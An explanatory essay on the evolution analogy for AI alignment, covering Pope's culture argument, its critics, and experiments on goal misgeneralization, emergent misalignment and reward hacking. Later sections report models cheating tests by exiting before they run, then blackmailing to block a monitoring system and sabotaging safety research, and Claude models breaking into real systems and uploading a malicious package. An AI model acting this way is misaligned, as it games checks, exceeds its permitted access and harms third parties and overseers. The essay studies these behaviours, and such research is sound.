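The sharp left turn is a claim about ability as well as values. Evolution improved our ancestors' brains slowly over millions of years. Then, with little further change to the brain, people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Those who expect a sharp left turn think training could similarly create something inside an AI that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them.

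In his April 2023 sequel, Pope argues that the human jump came from culture. When most animals die, everything they have learned is lost, and only their genes carry over. Humans pass some of their knowledge on to the next generation. He estimates the difference in speed as follows:

- A brain makes at least 2 updates a second.
- A generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, so each brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in that time.
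- Culture keeps 1/10,000 of what a generation learns.
- Evolution makes one update per generation, and this gathers no more information than one update to a brain.

That gives 1.2 billion × 1/10,000 = 120,000, so culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

The result depends heavily on the fraction of each person's learning that culture keeps, which Pope assumes. If culture kept only a billionth, it would barely be faster than evolution. The estimate also treats one update in one brain as equal to a generation of selection across a population. Even so, the speed of human history leaves little doubt that culture is much faster.

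Pope argues against expecting such a jump in AI, because developers, unlike evolution, don't throw away learning. To repeat the human case, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. This would be wasteful even for someone who cared only about ability. One training method with an inner and an outer loop used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of that inner-loop computation. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old computation would add relatively little.

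Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress, which could come from AIs doing AI research, as has since begun at the leading labs, or from AIs gathering their own new training data. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave room for experiments along the way. He thought AIs gathering their own data was the riskier route, because current models get their values mostly from their data.

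### Objections to the culture explanation

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected in October 2023 that other animals have culture too. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching adults, and humpback whales pick up songs from each other, but neither species has had anything like our takeoff. Pope can answer that a takeoff comes only when a species passes on enough knowledge, and that only humans have reached that point. But a fairly small improvement in brains may have taken our ancestors past it. If so, a small change in ability had enormous effects, which is close to what Soares fears from AI.

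Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed with Pope about what counts as evidence. Pope had compared evolution to a carmaker called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. In the example, insane space clowns run the company and use landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have almost nothing to learn from it. Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that it would be worth knowing if major companies really did this and still came to dominate the market with the world's most functional cars. A commenter on the post defended the example, arguing that the two cases only look alike and have entirely different causes.

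Pope's conclusion that evolution provides no evidence about AI requires certainty that culture explains the whole jump and that nothing similar can happen in AI. If someone is 70% sure of the first claim and 90% sure of the second, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. That leaves a 37% chance that evolution does provide some evidence about AI. Pope gives good reasons to discount this evidence heavily, but not to ignore it.

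Byrnes reviewed the dispute in January 2025 and argued that Pope had left out much of what makes progress possible. People have to come up with ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on them. Passing ideas on doesn't by itself separate good ideas from bad. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense and their judgement improves with practice. Byrnes also denied that the human jump was a single event. He thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years.

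Byrnes thought the public AI models of early 2025 couldn't yet do all of this to any significant degree. AIs could already get better at formal mathematics by practising, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. But no such check exists for philosophy, law or military strategy, where Byrnes thinks judgement matters most.

Byrnes and Pope also disagree about whether good values would survive this kind of progress. Pope argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Most people don't know how to make a devastating plague, but they know they are against it, so an AI could learn what people want even about things no one can do yet. Byrnes accepts that an AI could understand what people want, but he worries that its motivation to act on this might not last as its own discoveries keep changing its ideas and options.

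### Long chains of reasoning

Since Pope wrote the sequel, developers have trained models to work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. A commenter on the sequel asked whether this brings two-level optimization back. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and between adjustments the model may spend thousands of steps on a hard problem, trying ideas and dropping those that fail. The commenter thought extremely long chains came close to meeting Pope's conditions for a sharp left turn.

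Another commenter disagreed because evolution couldn't write what an animal saw or learned into its offspring's genes, while developers can reward or penalize a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. A model also starts each chain of reasoning with what it learned in training, including its representation of human values. The same commenter expected developers to eventually lose control over the reasoning, because human language isn't the best medium for every problem and models may come to reason in forms that people can't read.

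The scales also differ greatly. Pope's argument involves about a billion steps of inner learning for every outer step, so even a chain of a million steps would be a thousand times too short. A closer parallel to culture would be a way for discoveries made in one chain to outlast it. Models can already save notes for later models to use, and developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. Pope accepted that AIs refining their own training data would resemble human culture more closely than AIs doing AI research would. He still expected a smaller jump, because developers already put most of their computation into learning that the finished model keeps, while our ancestors before culture passed on almost nothing they learned.

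## What experiments on AI models show

When Pope gave more weight to results in machine learning, he was moving away from analogies altogether. Some critics think everyone should do the same. The 2026 essay that recast the evolution argument as a forecast compares the argument to predicting one war's casualties from the average of all past wars. The average is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but it hardly matters once they know who is fighting. The essay allows that evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but researchers can now train a model, put it in an unfamiliar situation and watch what it does.

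In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They point out that its chapter on training spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 on an invented AI company, but cites almost no research on real models. The book's online supplement lists real cases as signs that AIs have alien drives, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, since Hitler was a person. A commenter answered that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That's true, but if models pick up these vices from human writing, developers have a better chance of guessing what form misbehaviour will take.

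Another commenter objected that some failures might appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today is weak evidence. This objection is harder to answer. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, makes a related point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks researchers have definitely encountered the inner alignment problem, but haven't yet encountered the reasons for expecting it to be hard. Using experiments on today's models to predict how future ones will behave therefore still relies on a comparison. Today's models are a much closer comparison than evolution, but someone has to judge whether each result will hold as models become more capable.

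### What the two sides expect

Barnett and colleagues write that "you do get what you train for." Their example is a person who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, and who will very probably come to think so too. By contrast, Soares predicts in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AIs will care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways".

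Many results fit both views. If a system pursues something that always came with reward in training, it has learned to value what training rewarded, which is also a correlate of what its developers wanted. The two sides disagree about whether developers can predict which correlate a system will learn to value and how far it will be from what they intended.

### Agents in mazes

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

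In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether one can predict such mistakes from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to find an object of one shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

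Training had never asked the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score, s, for each agent and assumed that:

P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If red crosses score 1 point more than blue rings, the agent should pick the cross over the ring about 73% of the time. If blue rings also score 1 point more than black diamonds, it should pick the cross over the diamond about 88% of the time. An agent with no consistent preferences wouldn't follow this pattern. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had not used to calculate them.

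The agents' preferences also depended on their whole history. They kept valuing features from the first round even when the second round didn't reward those features. If both goals were red, the agent came to value red more and learned less about the second goal's shape. Similarly, psychologists have seen that a rat that already knows a light means food learns little about a tone that accompanies the light. Brown and Young used theories of animal learning to build a simple model of how an agent's preferences develop, and it predicted the agents' choices well.

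Pope would hope for this result, since past rewards predict later values. But the agents favoured shape over colour, although training had rewarded both equally. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a similar test, where an agent followed colour 89% of the time. A developer would have had to study the particular network to know which to expect. These small networks, trained in toy mazes, also have no concept of what their developers want.

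### From insecure code to general bad behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4o further on coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when people asked it about subjects other than coding, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

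How often the model did this depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is fairer, and it is still remarkable for a model fine-tuned only to write code.

Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). So training on code didn't cause the effect, and insecure code wasn't enough by itself. It seems to have mattered whether writing the code meant deceiving the user.

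Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible (r = 0.67), which is worrying if the trend continues. But the bad behaviour appeared late in training, after models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so developers could often avoid it by stopping early.

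Stopping early works only if developers notice the problem, and Dubiński and colleagues show how easily they could miss it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were when the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template. Even the educational version of the training data had a hidden effect on a newer model, GPT-4.1, which misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from that data.

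Shard theory suggests that some learned influences are active only in certain situations, so these results fit Pope's picture of human learning quite well. They also fit the pessimists' fear that a system will pass its tests and behave differently once people use it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that such changes are predictable. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal response to each of 822 prompts was from its average response to the training data. After the training, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. They could also roughly halve the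 effect by rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. This supports Pope's view that values depend on training in a regular way, but nobody could have worked out how by studying people.

### People don't change like this

The LessWrong essay that compared training to dog breeding admits that people's personalities rarely change so wildly after recent rewards. A programmer whose boss rewards careless work may become a careless programmer, but probably won't start praising Hitler. Li and colleagues mention a stranger case. Other researchers produced emergent misalignment by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, even though people with odd taste in music are not noticeably more evil than anyone else.

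This is evidence against human learning being a close match for AI training. One possible explanation is that a language model has learned from its training text to imitate a huge range of characters, and the extra training changes which one it plays, whereas a person has spent a lifetime being one character. Li and colleagues reject this explanation because prompting a model to act evil doesn't produce the pattern they found, in which harmfulness falls with distance from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues think models may learn a different character for each kind of context, which would explain the fishing trip. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open, because supporters of each explanation have used different data and models.

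These experiments don't make evolution a better analogy, because natural selection can't transform an adult's character through a few thousand examples. But pessimists can fairly point out that narrow training produced broad tendencies nobody had chosen, and that Betley's team found them by accident.

### Cheating with and without permission

The models in Betley's experiment learned from examples of bad behaviour that researchers had prepared. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model can become misaligned through reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. For example, a model can write a program that exits before any tests run, so that none fails. The researchers used coding environments from Anthropic's production training and gave the model information about how to cheat.

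*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that as a model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that standard alignment training fixed the model's behaviour in chat but not when it worked on tasks as an agent.

When MacDiarmid's team told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

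Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so cheating was often the only way to pass. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so nearly every time. They also became more likely to misbehave in other situations, such as by blackmailing someone to prevent the launch of a monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had permission to cheat scored about the same on the tests for this wider misbehavior as models that had never learned to cheat.

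Human learning makes sense of this in a way that evolution doesn't. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a model that cheats while treating cheating as forbidden practises breaking rules, but a model that has permission to cheat doesn't. Similarly, children who bluff at cards don't usually become liars, because bluffing is part of the game. Natural selection, by contrast, favours whatever leaves more offspring, regardless of how the organism understands what it is doing.

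The remedy isn't fully reliable, though. Another team that replicated Anthropic's study found that the remedy had no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that models that seemed fine on ordinary questions could misbehave when a prompt resembled the one that gave permission in training, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. Training a model on its own answers, as reward-based training does, made this misbehavior less common but didn't eliminate it.

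### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas today's language models can explain fitness, honesty or human welfare in detail. But a model can also use its knowledge of honesty to write a convincing fictional liar, so having the concept doesn't determine how the model will behave.

The dog-breeding essay gives an example of a concept that does affect behaviour. Developers train models to recognize when a distressed user has an irrational belief and to steer them gently back to reality. The most common failure is that the model encourages the delusion, because developers have also trained it to please people. The model may understand that the belief is irrational whether it corrects the user or encourages them.

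In a similar experiment, Jose and Stastny tried to change a model's opinion of cheating before training, instead of giving it permission to cheat during training. They first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. This appeared to work, as the model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debates, and approved of its own cheating.

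Jose and Stastny then trained the model to cheat. The documents made misalignment worse, with models trained on them scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that weren't. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character. When they instead used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical positions, the models adopted those positions after learning to cheat.

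The experiment used only one model, with four or five training runs per condition, so other models might respond differently. But the model gave the right answers about cheating, and those answers were a poor guide to what it would become after more training. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to check an AI's values by asking about them.

### Models that attacked real systems

Laboratory experiments can exaggerate a problem, because researchers often build them to produce it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four unplanned incidents. Claude models were taking security tests in which they had to break into a fictional target. According to the instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into real systems.

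In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof. Yet when they showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The researchers call this biased reasoning and say the model was also reckless in pursuing its task.

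The experiments found no sign of any goal beyond the task, and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. This looks more like a person absorbed in a job who explains away reasons to stop than like an alien drive. It fits Barnett's "You do get what you train for" fairly well, if training mostly rewards finishing tasks. But developers also want models to stop when finishing would hurt someone, and they didn't get that.

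Anthropic found no single cause of the tendency in the training. Biased reasoning occurred during reward-based training but didn't become more frequent as that training went on, so the rewards may not have directly encouraged it. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced it. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Developers can apparently weaken such a tendency once they know about it, but Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown that it was this severe.
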